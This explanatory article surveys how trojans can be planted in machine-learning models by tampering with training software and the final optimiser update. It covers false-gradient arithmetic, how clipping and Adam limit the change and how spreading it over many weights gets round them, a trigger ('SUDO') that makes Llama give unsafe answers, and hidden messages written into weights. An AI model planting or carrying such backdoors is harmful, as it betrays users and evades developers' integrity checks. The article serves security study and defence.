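# Trojan insertion through the training pipeline: tampering with a model's final optimiser update

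## What is a trojan inserted through the training pipeline?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. Attackers usually plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data. To insert a trojan through the training pipeline, they instead leave the data alone and tamper with the software that trains the model. In the narrowest form of this attack, the only malicious change the software makes to the model is the last one before saving it.

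### From data to weights

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, layer after layer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large language model has billions of them, and they determine how it responds to any input.

Training is a search for good values for a model's weights, and *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) gives the textbook account of it. The software runs the current model on examples and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The optimiser shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One such shift of all the weights is an optimiser update. The software repeats the cycle until the loss stops falling or the budget runs out, which can take many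 thousands of updates in a large run.

During training, the software saves checkpoints to disk. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, often with the optimiser's internal state, from which an interrupted run can resume. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems, that developers routinely save checkpoints and log the model's error on unseen data beside each one.

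A modern language model goes through this loop several times, each time with different data and a different measure of error. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or acts in an environment, a reward signal scores the results, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers then often compress the model for deployment, commonly by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

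A released model therefore has several final updates behind it. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each end in one, which is the last optimiser update before the developer saves the weights for release or passes them to the next stage. Compression may have none, because simple quantisation only rounds the weights, but some methods train the compressed model further and so end in their own final update. The choice of update matters to an attacker because a trojan inserted at the end of pre-training might be erased by the extensive training that follows, whereas rounding may be the only change made after the last update of reinforcement learning.

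### Triggers and attack success

The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They built a detector for US traffic signs that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, is on it. The square is the trigger, the input feature or condition that activates the trojan. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was 90.3%. On ordinary signs the detector's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean detector. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph is limited evidence, but it does show the trigger working outside the dataset.

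An attacker needs both numbers to be good, since a model that fails on ordinary inputs will not pass acceptance tests. The trigger must also be rare in normal use, or testers will find it by accident, according to the documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for trojan research. Ideally the attacker can produce the trigger at will. If not, it can be something that occurs naturally at times the attacker can foresee. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a trojan that works without anyone altering the input, in which a text classifier rates as positive every review that contains a certain name.

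With language models, the condition can be looser still. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant in 2028 that writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software project, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. The attackers keep the rate of bugs low so that they pass for ordinary mistakes, so a high attack success rate is not always the aim. Banerjee and Aarne also report a real but cruder case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the language model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

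It is uncertain whether a trojan inserted at an early stage survives the later ones, and experiments on small image models have given mixed results. Gu and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of a trojaned US traffic-sign detector on Swedish signs. The new detector got 74.9% of clean signs right but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, so part of the trojan had carried over. When Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland continued training a trojaned network on legitimate data, the share of triggers that worked fell from more than 99% to under 6%. Neither result is strong evidence about a language model with billions of weights. A developer also cannot rely on compression to remove a trojan. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists among earlier attacks a trojan that stays dormant at full precision and becomes active once the developer quantises the weights.

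### Data, computation and saved weights

In the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an attacker might control part of the data or its labels, the code of the learning algorithm, or the model's parameters (its weights) during training. A trojan can enter through any of these three.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and every later step in the pipeline runs as intended. Gu and colleagues made their sign detector this way. Pliny also used data poisoning, and needed no access to the developer's systems.

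An attack on the computation leaves the training examples clean and changes what the software does with them. It targets the training stack, which is all the software between data and weights, including the training script, the framework, its libraries, compilers and drivers. Clifford and colleagues map attacks of this kind, including one that only changes the order in which examples reach the model and one that alters the loss. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review that distinguishes six attack surfaces, rates code poisoning as the least demanding for the attacker, who does not need to see the data or the model's architecture, and as the one that could have the most victims.

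An attacker can edit saved weights directly, or replace the whole file with weights prepared elsewhere, which is called a model swap. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that this preparation can take minutes to hours, whereas the original training would usually have taken weeks to months. They started from a finished model and retrained it to respond to a trigger, without using its original training data. Across five applications, the trojan raised the error on the original test data by an average of 2.35 percentage points.

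The terms used in the literature don't consistently distinguish these routes. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) treats "backdoor attacks" and "data poisoning attacks" as synonyms, while TrojAI reserves "data poisoning" for attacks that make a model generally ineffective. Neither usage suits a trojan inserted without poisoned examples. It is clearer to use "data poisoning" for one route of insertion and "trojan" for the result, whichever route was used.

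The final-update attack tampers with the training computation. The attacker's code runs inside the training job and alters or overwrites the result of the last update before the job saves the weights. An inspector would find clean training data and a weights file that nobody has changed since the job saved it.

Tampering with the final update can closely resemble tampering with the saved weights. If the malicious code discards the computed update and writes in weights prepared elsewhere, the saved weights are identical to those a model swap would leave. Against swaps, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and checksums, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. A checksum can reveal a swap made after saving, but not a change made before it, because the developer then fingerprints and signs the trojaned weights. This is an inference from how checksums work, and no published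 experiment appears to test exactly one tampered final update. However, Gu and colleagues' earlier threat model covers the general possibility, since it allows a malicious trainer to change the training procedure at will or set the weights by hand.

### Replacing a model and steering it

An attacker inside the training job can insert a trojan in two ways. They can choose the weights and write them in directly (replacement), or corrupt the signal that the optimiser follows so that ordinary training finds weights that contain the trojan (steering).

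Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack is pure steering, because their code alters only the computation of the loss. During training, the code makes copies of the inputs with the trigger added, computes a second loss for the behaviour the attacker wants, and blends it with the genuine loss. The optimiser then minimises the blended loss as usual. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker sees neither the training data nor the resulting model. Replacement requires more knowledge, since the attacker has to prepare weights that fit the model's architecture and match its normal performance closely enough to be mistaken for it.

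Steering, by contrast, takes many updates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code can save computation by waiting until the model is nearly trained, but it still acts over many updates. A single update of ordinary size may well be too weak. Liu and colleagues at Purdue found that small changes to a finished face-recognition model could hardly plant a trojan, because the original weights had more influence on the output. The model still tended to identify a face with the trigger correctly. An attack confined to one final update would therefore probably have to replace the model's weights, with a change as large as the distance between the current weights and the attacker's.

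The most similar well-studied attack is in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. A compromised participant can send a malicious update instead, and NIST lists this attack, called model replacement, among the known ones. It adds that most such trojans fade unless the compromised participants keep taking part. Later updates from honest participants overwrite them. An attacker who tampers with the last update of the last training stage does not face that problem.

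### Sabotage, subversion and integrity

An attacker with the same access could instead make the model less capable or wasteful of computing power, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. In subversion, the attacker embeds behaviour that makes the model serve the attacker's interests. The two authors rank three kinds of subversion from least to most sophisticated: a systematic political slant, trojans with a trigger, and "secret loyalties", which they treat as a future threat. A model with a secret loyalty would scheme for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. Routine performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, and questions about politics tend to reveal a consistent slant, but a trojan with a rare trigger can pass both kinds of test.

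Information security divides such harms into violations of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an attacker who steals a model's weights violates it. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and the usual example of a violation is an attack that takes a data centre offline. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted, and trojans violate it. Sources draw these boundaries differently. NIST counts attacks that degrade a model's accuracy as attacks on availability, while Banerjee and Aarne classify sabotage under integrity.

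A model has integrity if its weights are what the authorised process produced, with no secret change. Good behaviour in tests cannot establish this, because integrity depends on how the weights were produced. If someone secretly tampers with only the final update of a training run, the model lacks integrity even though every earlier update was authentic.

### Early history

Clifford and colleagues trace the idea of hiding a trojan in the tools to Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. Geigel (2013) built an early trojan for neural networks using a compromised dataset and modified code. It was more like conventional malware than a trojan that makes a model misread signs. The weights carried an encoded payload, which the system interpreted when given a specific input.

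The field in its current form dates from 2017. That year, Gu and colleagues published their traffic-sign work, the Maryland group described trojans in networks bought from a vendor, and Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) published their retraining method in a Purdue technical report. All three assumed an attacker who trains the model or obtains a finished one. In 2020 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov dropped that assumption. Their attacker contributes code to a training library, and the victim runs that code on trusted data and machines.

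In later work, Clifford and colleagues put a trojan into the compiler that prepares a finished model for deployment. They reported a 100% attack success rate with no effect on clean inputs. Their trojan is in the compiled program and does not change the trained weights, so this is not a final-update attack, although it also enters through software. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the modern analogue of Thompson's compiler, and credits the security company Protect AI with the first confirmed examples of such insertions outside the laboratory.

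## How can the last update change what a model does?

An optimiser update is a subtraction. In plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, the software multiplies the gradient by a small constant called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The formula applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 2, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95. Subtracting a small multiple of a real gradient lowers the loss, but the optimiser can subtract any list of numbers of the right length, even one that didn't come from data.

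### Reaching any set of weights

Suppose an attacker wants the model to end up with particular weights. Rearranging the formula gives the gradient that takes it there:

false gradient = (old weights − target weights) ÷ learning rate

One update with this gradient moves the weights exactly to the target, however far away it is. A model swap is therefore the limiting case of a tampered update, in which the old weights cancel out of the result.

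An attacker who controls only part of the update can do the same. Large training runs divide the examples among many machines, each of which computes a gradient from its share, and the software then averages the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious machine can make this average equal any list of numbers. The machine sends whatever brings the total to the desired value. If three honest machines send 1, 2 and 3 for some weight and the attacker wants an average of −100, the fourth machine sends −406. The attacker has to know what the others sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. Malicious code that runs after the averaging doesn't need this knowledge, because it can replace the result.

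The model-replacement attack in federated learning is based on this. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes a participant who scales up their update so that averaging replaces the shared model with one they prepared. The trojan works immediately after that one round. The attack is more effective when the shared model is close to convergence, when further training hardly changes it, and a final update usually comes at about that stage.

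Blanchard and colleagues proposed a defence called Krum, which selects the one contribution closest to its neighbours instead of averaging them all. It tolerates malicious machines if they make up somewhat less than half of the total. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that a more robust way of combining contributions is not enough by itself, because researchers have designed attacks that get past the standard rules. A more basic problem is that Krum relies on a trustworthy central server to apply the update and on a majority of honest machines. Tampered training software breaks the first condition if it runs on that server, and the second if every machine has installed it.

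### Before or after the optimiser

Real training jobs do more arithmetic than the simple formula shows when they turn a gradient into a weight update. Many first clip the gradient, which means that if its length exceeds a set limit, they scale the whole gradient down to that limit. The length is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries.

The optimiser then rescales what is left. A common choice is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. For each weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v. At the default settings, and leaving out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, one Adam step is:

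m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m ÷ √v

Dividing by √v largely cancels out the size of the gradients. Multiplying every gradient in the run by a hundred leaves the steps the same. A weight with a steady gradient moves by about one learning rate per step, whether that gradient is 0.01 or 100.

A false gradient that enters before this stage can therefore move a weight only a limited distance. Kingma and Ba bound one step at the learning rate times 0.1 ÷ √0.001, or about 3.16 learning rates at the default settings. A weight reaches this bound if its gradient was zero at every earlier step. When a false gradient g then arrives, m becomes 0.1 × g and √v becomes about 0.0316 × g, so g cancels and leaves a ratio of 3.16. At the default learning rate of 0.001, the weight moves by about 0.003, however large g is.

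A weight that training has been updating is harder to shift. If its gradients have been fluctuating around zero with a typical size of 1, a single false gradient of the same size adds only 0.1 to m and leaves v almost unchanged, so the weight moves by roughly a tenth of the learning rate.

An attacker who can corrupt several gradients in a row can exceed Kingma and Ba's figure of 3.16 learning rates per step. Two equal gradients after a long stretch of zeros make the second step about 4.2 learning rates long. *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (Akrout and Tweed, 2021) proves a bound that holds for any sequence of gradients, which is about 7.3 learning rates at the default settings. The attacker is therefore still limited to a few learning rates per step.

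So where the attacker interferes in the calculation matters a great deal. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, notes that clipping and scaling can shrink the trace a tampered gradient leaves in the weights, which is one reason its check compares gradients instead. Code that writes to the weights after the optimiser has finished is not limited in this way and can set any weight to any value. The bounds also assume that m and v are averages of past gradients, so they no longer hold if the attacker can overwrite those stored values. *OVIG* places attacks on the optimiser's stored state outside its scope.

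### A classifier with three weights

For example, a very small email filter might describe each message by three numbers, multiply them by its weights (2, −1, 0) and add the products to get a score. It delivers messages with a positive score and blocks those with a negative one. The third number records whether the message contains a certain rare character, and it is zero for every message in the clean data.

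The filter blocks a message described by (1, 3, 0), because its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = −1. Adding the rare character changes the description to (1, 3, 1). The score is still −1, since the third weight is zero.

Now the attacker sets the third weight to 10, which gives the filter a trojan with the rare character as its trigger. The message with that character scores 2 − 3 + 10 = 9 and gets through. Messages without it score the same as before, because the third weight is multiplied by zero.

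The attacker can make this change through the gradient in one step of plain gradient descent, but at a learning rate of 0.1 this requires a gradient of −100 on the third weight and zero on the others. Clipping the gradient to a length of 1 reduces the −100 to −1, so the weight moves by only 0.1. The table compares the routes. The Adam row also uses a learning rate of 0.1 and assumes a long run in which the third weight's gradient has always been zero.

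| What happens in the last step | Third weight afterwards | Score of (1, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0 | −1 |
| False gradient of −100, plain gradient descent | 10 | 9 |
| The same gradient, clipped to length 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| The same gradient, passed through Adam | about 0.32 | about −0.68 |
| Direct write after the update | 10 | 9 |

With clipping, the score reaches exactly zero after ten tampered steps and turns positive on the eleventh. With Adam, the attacker needs three steps at this learning rate, which is a hundred times Adam's default, and would need a few hundred at the default of 0.001. So in this model, an attacker who can corrupt only one gradient fails if the software clips gradients or uses Adam, while an attacker who can write to the weights succeeds immediately.

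### Why clean tests can miss the change

No test on clean messages can expose this trojan, because the original and altered filters give every clean message the same score. The clean data never uses one of the features, so that feature's weight can take any value without changing these scores.

Manoj and Blum (2021) generalise this in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* by defining the memorisation capacity of a learning problem, roughly the number of irrelevant groups of inputs that a classifier could label arbitrarily while still classifying all normal data correctly. A linear classifier has such capacity whenever the clean data spans fewer dimensions than the classifier has. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor by shifting an input in a direction in which the clean data never varies. If the classifier has far more dimensions than the data needs, even a randomly chosen direction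 will probably work, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data looks like.

Manoj and Blum's theorems are about data poisoning, where the victim's own training has to produce the trojaned classifier. Tampering with an update should be easier, because the trojaned weights only have to exist and the attacker can put them in place. Manoj and Blum also show that when the trigger is small and the learner limits the size of the weights, training on enough poisoned examples cannot reach zero error, and a careful developer could notice the error that remains. Tampering with an update avoids this warning sign when the training data is clean, because there are no poisoned examples to cause the error.

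Some models lack this spare room. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) includes the converse result that no such data-poisoning attack can succeed when the memorisation capacity for the available triggers is zero. Memorisation capacity is defined by which classifiers are possible, not by how training finds them, so the same limit should apply to weights that an attacker writes directly. If the rare character appeared in clean email, a third weight of 10 would let some ordinary spam through, and a tester could see the errors.

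Those errors are easier to notice the more often the character appears. If one clean message in a thousand contains it, the trojan can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test that reports only the average could easily miss a drop that small, especially if the tester has no untampered version for comparison. Large neural networks probably have ample spare capacity for a trojan, since the trojaned traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs.

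Su and colleagues found that tampering can change chosen predictions in larger models with little effect on average accuracy. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-152, and a language model, Qwen3-4B, for 10,000 steps each, once normally and once with tampered gradients. The attacker chose ten predictions to change and tampered with one stretch of 100 steps for each, and all ten changed in both models. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, or eight more errors per 10,000 images. The language model's accuracy in predicting single tokens, the word fragments it works with, rose by 0.024 points. The share of whole sequences it got right fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, which is a larger change, but the normal model already did badly on that measure.

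This is good evidence that a few targeted changes can go unnoticed in an average score. It is weaker evidence about trojans, because the attacker changed the answers to ten particular inputs without planting a trigger that works on new ones, and took hundreds of steps to do it rather than one final update.

### Many small changes add up

The limits on a single step protect a large model much less than a model with three weights. Suppose the email filter had 10,000 rarely used features and the trigger set each of them to 1. If one update raised each of their weights by 0.003, which is just inside Kingma and Ba's bound at the default learning rate, the score of a message with the trigger would rise by 10,000 × 0.003 = 30, even though no single weight would have changed by an amount that stands out.

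*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used the same argument about inputs to explain why imperceptible changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. If n inputs each shift by a small amount ε in the most damaging direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the output shifts by ε × m × n. No input changes by more than ε, but the shift in the output grows with n. A linear score is a sum of weights times features, so the arithmetic is the same when the weights shift and the input stays fixed.

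Clipping restricts the attacker more tightly than Adam's limit on each weight, because it caps the length of the whole gradient. The attacker can still move the score further by spreading the change over many weights. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a clipping limit of 1, the whole step can have a length of at most 0.1. If the attacker puts all of it into one weight, the score moves by 0.1, as in the three-weight filter. If the attacker spreads it evenly over 10,000 weights, each weight moves by only 0.001, but the score moves by 10. In general, spreading a clipped step evenly over n weights multiplies its effect by the square root of n.

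The features don't have to be zero on clean data either. Suppose each of the 10,000 features is +1 or −1 at random in ordinary messages, and the trigger sets them all to one fixed pattern. The attacker moves each weight by 0.003, up or down to match the pattern. On a message with the trigger, the contributions from these changes all have the same sign and add up to 30. On an ordinary message, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is 0.003 × √10,000 = 0.3. Only ordinary messages whose scores were already close to zero would get a different answer.

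These numbers can overstate what an attacker could achieve through the gradient in a real training run. The shift of 0.003 per weight applies to weights that had no gradient before. For weights in regular use, a single false gradient of ordinary size moves each by about a tenth of the learning rate, which reduces the total shift from 30 to about 1. Developers also commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. At a hundredth of Adam's default, the shift of 30 becomes 0.3. However, in a model with billions of weights, the attacker can move far more than 10,000 together. Clipping and Adam are unreliable as security measures because they were designed to keep training stable, and the protection they give depends on settings chosen for other reasons.

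### What the toy model leaves out

The email filter is linear, so doubling a change to a weight doubles its effect on the score, and the effects of separate changes add. Neural networks are not linear, because they apply functions between layers that bend or cut off the sums, and a change to an early weight alters what every later layer receives. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples by tracing how real networks respond along the straight line from an image to a slightly altered copy. Even over such small distances, the response was significantly non-linear, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper measured changes to inputs, but there is little reason to expect the response to weight changes to be more linear. The sum of 10,000 small shifts therefore explains how small changes could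 produce a large effect, but it does not predict the effect of any particular change to a real network.

An attacker could compute the gradient for a malicious goal, such as "deliver every message with the trigger", and take one huge step along it. This is unreliable because a gradient only describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the weights. Kingma and Ba describe the limit on Adam's steps as a kind of trust region, an area around the current weights beyond which the current gradient gives too little information. A step far outside that area may plant no trojan, or damage the model so badly that any test would reveal it.

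An attacker can put suitable weights in place with a single write, so the hard part of the attack is finding them. The toy model hides this difficulty because anyone can see that its third feature is unused and work out a suitable weight by hand. In a large network, the weights aren't labelled by purpose, and the attacker would normally have to find a good combination by training elsewhere over many small steps, as Liu, Ma and colleagues did. The result also has to fit the victim's model at the moment of tampering. A change prepared on an earlier checkpoint may no longer work once honest training has moved the other weights, and replacing the whole model with a prepared one discards whatever the honest run has learned since that checkpoint.

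## What have experiments with tampered training software shown?

Tampered training software can plant trojans that work almost every time. Researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers in 2020 and, by 2026, on language models with up to eight billion weights. Their malicious code usually acted over hundreds or thousands of updates, so they have mostly not tested how little tampering is enough.

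### Trojans from clean data

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack alters the loss computation. The attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but not the settings of the run, so they can't easily decide in advance how much weight to give the malicious goal. With too little weight, the model doesn't learn the trojan, and with too much, it gets worse at its real task.

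The code solves this by working out the proportions during training. It computes a separate gradient for each goal and blends the two so that the combined gradient is as short as possible. A small step against this blend reduces both losses, unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and cancel out.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on four tasks. The hardest was classifying images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, for which they used the small classifier ResNet-18. The table compares normal and trojaned models. "Trigger success" is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

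| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy, normal → trojaned | Trigger success, normal → trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Single pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy placed in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
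| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces in a photo | Single pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Rating film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The ImageNet trojans all make the model label any triggered picture "hen". The next two trojans in the table perform more complex tasks. In the number reader, one trigger makes the model add the two digits and another makes it multiply them. In the face counter, the trigger switches the model to identifying four particular people. Its lower success rate of 62% suggests that a complicated hidden task is harder to plant. The figure for film reviews overstates the trojan's effect, because a normal model already rated 53% of the test reviews containing the name as positive.

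The attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but its code ran for a long time during training. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained on ImageNet from scratch, the code was active for roughly the last 30 of 90 epochs (passes through the training data), or about 150,000 updates at 256 images per update. The fine-tuning runs were shorter, but the code tampered with all of their roughly 50,000 updates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't report how few tampered updates would have been enough to insert the trojan.

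Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested an even more limited attacker, whose malicious code controls only which examples reach the model and when. It does not change the loss or the examples themselves. Training software normally draws examples at random in small groups called batches and computes one gradient per batch. Developers rarely check that the draw is random.

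The order matters because each update changes the weights at which the software computes the next gradient. Shumailov and colleagues write the total change over an epoch of plain gradient descent, with learning rate η, as:

change in weights ≈ −η × (sum of the batch gradients at the starting weights) + η² × (a term that depends on the order)

The first term is the same in any order, so an attacker who only reorders the batches can affect training only through the second. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, hostile orderings cut the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. The attack barely affected a classifier of news articles. Because the second term contains the square of the learning rate, the effect should shrink quickly when developers lower the learning rate late in a run. Shumailov and colleagues' tests of different settings also suggest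 that the attack needs a sufficiently high learning rate.

To plant a trojan, the attacker must do more than reorder the training data. The malicious code computes the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, draws 300 random batches of ordinary images, and trains the model on the batch whose gradient is most similar to it. Some images may therefore appear repeatedly and others not at all. The model never sees a triggered image or a false label, but its weights change roughly as if it had.

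The results depended heavily on the trigger. Shumailov and colleagues attacked VGG16, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10. When the code could compute gradients on the model itself, a flag-like pattern across the whole image worked on 91% of images at the smallest batch size and 69% at the largest. When the code had to estimate gradients from a substitute model trained alongside, the same pattern worked on 49% to 68% of images. A pattern of nine white lines, which changed the image by the same amount, never worked on more than 34% of images, and its success rate stayed below 18% with the substitute model. An untampered model gives the attacker's answer about 10% of the time by chance.

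Success also varied widely with the attacker's target class, which makes the attack unreliable. For the flag-like pattern, the standard deviation across classes was between 13 and 23 percentage points. Ordinary data poisoning succeeded more than 99% of the time on the same model. The attack is hard to notice because clean accuracy stayed close to normal, at 78.5% compared with 79.6% in the most successful case.

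### One poisoned image, amplified

The recent work gives the malicious code more access. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer has installed a malicious extension to the runtime, the software that carries out a model's arithmetic on the hardware. Developers install runtime extensions to make training faster. The malicious extension can read and change gradients and weights after the gradients are computed and before the optimiser's step.

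For the attack on image classifiers, someone must also place at least one poisoned image in the training data. The image contains the trigger, the attacker's chosen label and a faint mark agreed in advance. When the extension detects the mark, it stores the image, adds it to many later batches and scales up the resulting gradients. The model then trains as if the data contained many poisoned images.

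Rahaman and colleagues tested two existing triggers, a visible white square and a subtle warping of the whole image, on ResNet-18. The table gives the attack success rate with a single poisoned image, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | White square, alone → amplified | Warping, alone → amplified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% → 97.2% | 3.2% → 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% → 94.7% | 1.2% → 96.1% |
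| ImageNet | 0.1% → 92.9% | 1.2% → 92.0% |

The paper summarises this as over 97% on all three datasets, but its figures support that only for CIFAR-10. Even so, one poisoned image, which does almost nothing by itself, produces a trojan that works more than nine times in ten when combined with the extension. The trojaned models lost less than two percentage points of clean accuracy, more than in the blind attack but little enough to pass for normal variation between runs.

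One image is 0.002% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so a thousandfold amplification would raise its effective share to 2%. Rahaman and colleagues instead give these figures as 0.02% and 20%. Either the extension repeated the image more often than they state, or an effective share of 2% is enough. It is therefore hard to tell from the paper how much tampering the attack needs.

Most of these experiments used scripts that imitated the extension. Rahaman and colleagues then built the attack into a production runtime and got identical success rates. This is good evidence that the attack works in real software, but it isn't an independent replication, because both versions started from the same trained model and used the same data and random seed.

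The attack also differs greatly from tampering with a single update, because the extension counts marked images during the first epoch and repeats them from the second epoch onwards. The extension has nothing to amplify if the poisoned image never reaches the training data.

### One participant in a shared run

In two experiments from 2026, the attacker controlled one part of a training run shared among several parties. These experiments are relevant here because the attacker changes weights, or submits changed weights, while the other parties train honestly.

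Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* covers training in which the parties divide the model itself. Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised machine learning, split Llama 3.2, a language model with one billion weights, into four consecutive groups of layers and gave the attacker the second. This attacker receives only the numbers that the first group passes on and never sees the model's input or output text. The attacker must know the weights from which training starts, which is realistic when the starting model is public.

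Before the run, the attacker trains a private copy of the model to give unsafe answers when the prompt contains the word "SUDO" and safe answers otherwise, changing only the weights in the second group. The attacker then subtracts the starting weights from the trained ones to find how much each weight changed. During the real run, the attacker gradually adds these differences to the group's weights over a few hundred steps.

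The trojaned model gave unsafe answers to 94% of prompts with the trigger, but on prompts without the trigger it behaved much like a normally trained model. Another language model, Llama Guard 3, judged which answers were unsafe. After Gensyn gave the model further safety training, the trojan still worked on more than 60% of prompts with the trigger.

Changes prepared in advance can still work despite honest training. Gensyn's attacker computed the changes on the starting weights and added them in instalments while the rest of the model was training, and they still worked. However, the instalments gave the rest of the model time to adapt to each change, which a single write at the end would not.

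Gensyn also tried adding all the differences at once, at the start of the run. The error on held-out data rose sharply, which would have alerted anyone watching it, and the later safety training erased the trojan. Neither result rules out an attack through a single update. At the start of the run, the model still had the weights from which the attacker had prepared the trojan, so adding the full differences produced the attacker's private copy. The error therefore probably rose because this copy was bad at the task the run was meant to teach, and a better-prepared copy might not cause such a rise. The erasure would not matter to an attacker who acts after all safety training is over, but Gensyn did not test a single addition at that point.

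*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a normal reported loss does not prove that the gradients were normal, so a normal loss curve isn't strong evidence of honest training.

In the other arrangement, federated learning, each party trains a full copy of the model and a central server combines the results. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single malicious party could make a shared language model unsafe. They ran their tests on three widely used models that already had safety training.

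The server in their experiments can reject contributed models that perform badly on ordinary tasks. It can also send each model harmful requests and reject those that comply. Both checks worked against a crude attack, but an attack with a trigger had a success rate of 80% and a detection rate of only 7%, with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The second check fails because the server doesn't know the trigger, which is the usual reason tests miss trojans.

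The attacker in Tang and colleagues' experiment has less access to the shared run than malicious training software would have, controlling one contribution but not the server or the other parties' work. But that contribution comes from a whole local training run on harmful examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about what one optimiser update can do. It does show that one bad contribution among honest ones can plant a trojan in a language model.

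### Tampering at the end of training

Rahaman and colleagues also used their extension on language models, where it acted only after normal training had finished. They used it to steal the training run's settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, which can take weeks of computing to find. They leaked these settings in two ways, both relevant to a final-update attack even though neither made a model dangerous.

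In the first, the extension hid the settings in the weights as a 14-bit message. It made tiny changes to 1,024 weights for each bit, after the last step of training and before the job saved the model. An accomplice who later downloaded the weights could decode the message. Rahaman and colleagues ran this 57 times, on five models from DistilGPT-2 to LLaMA-2-7B, and recovered every bit each time. To measure the harm to the model, they used perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and found that it changed by at most 0.0024.

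This is the clearest demonstration that tampered software can write to a language model's weights after the last update and before the file is saved. But the message has no effect on what the model does, and the extension could store it in almost any set of large weights, whereas a trojan needs a particular combination of changes. The tiny change in perplexity therefore doesn't show how much a trojan written this way would disturb the model.

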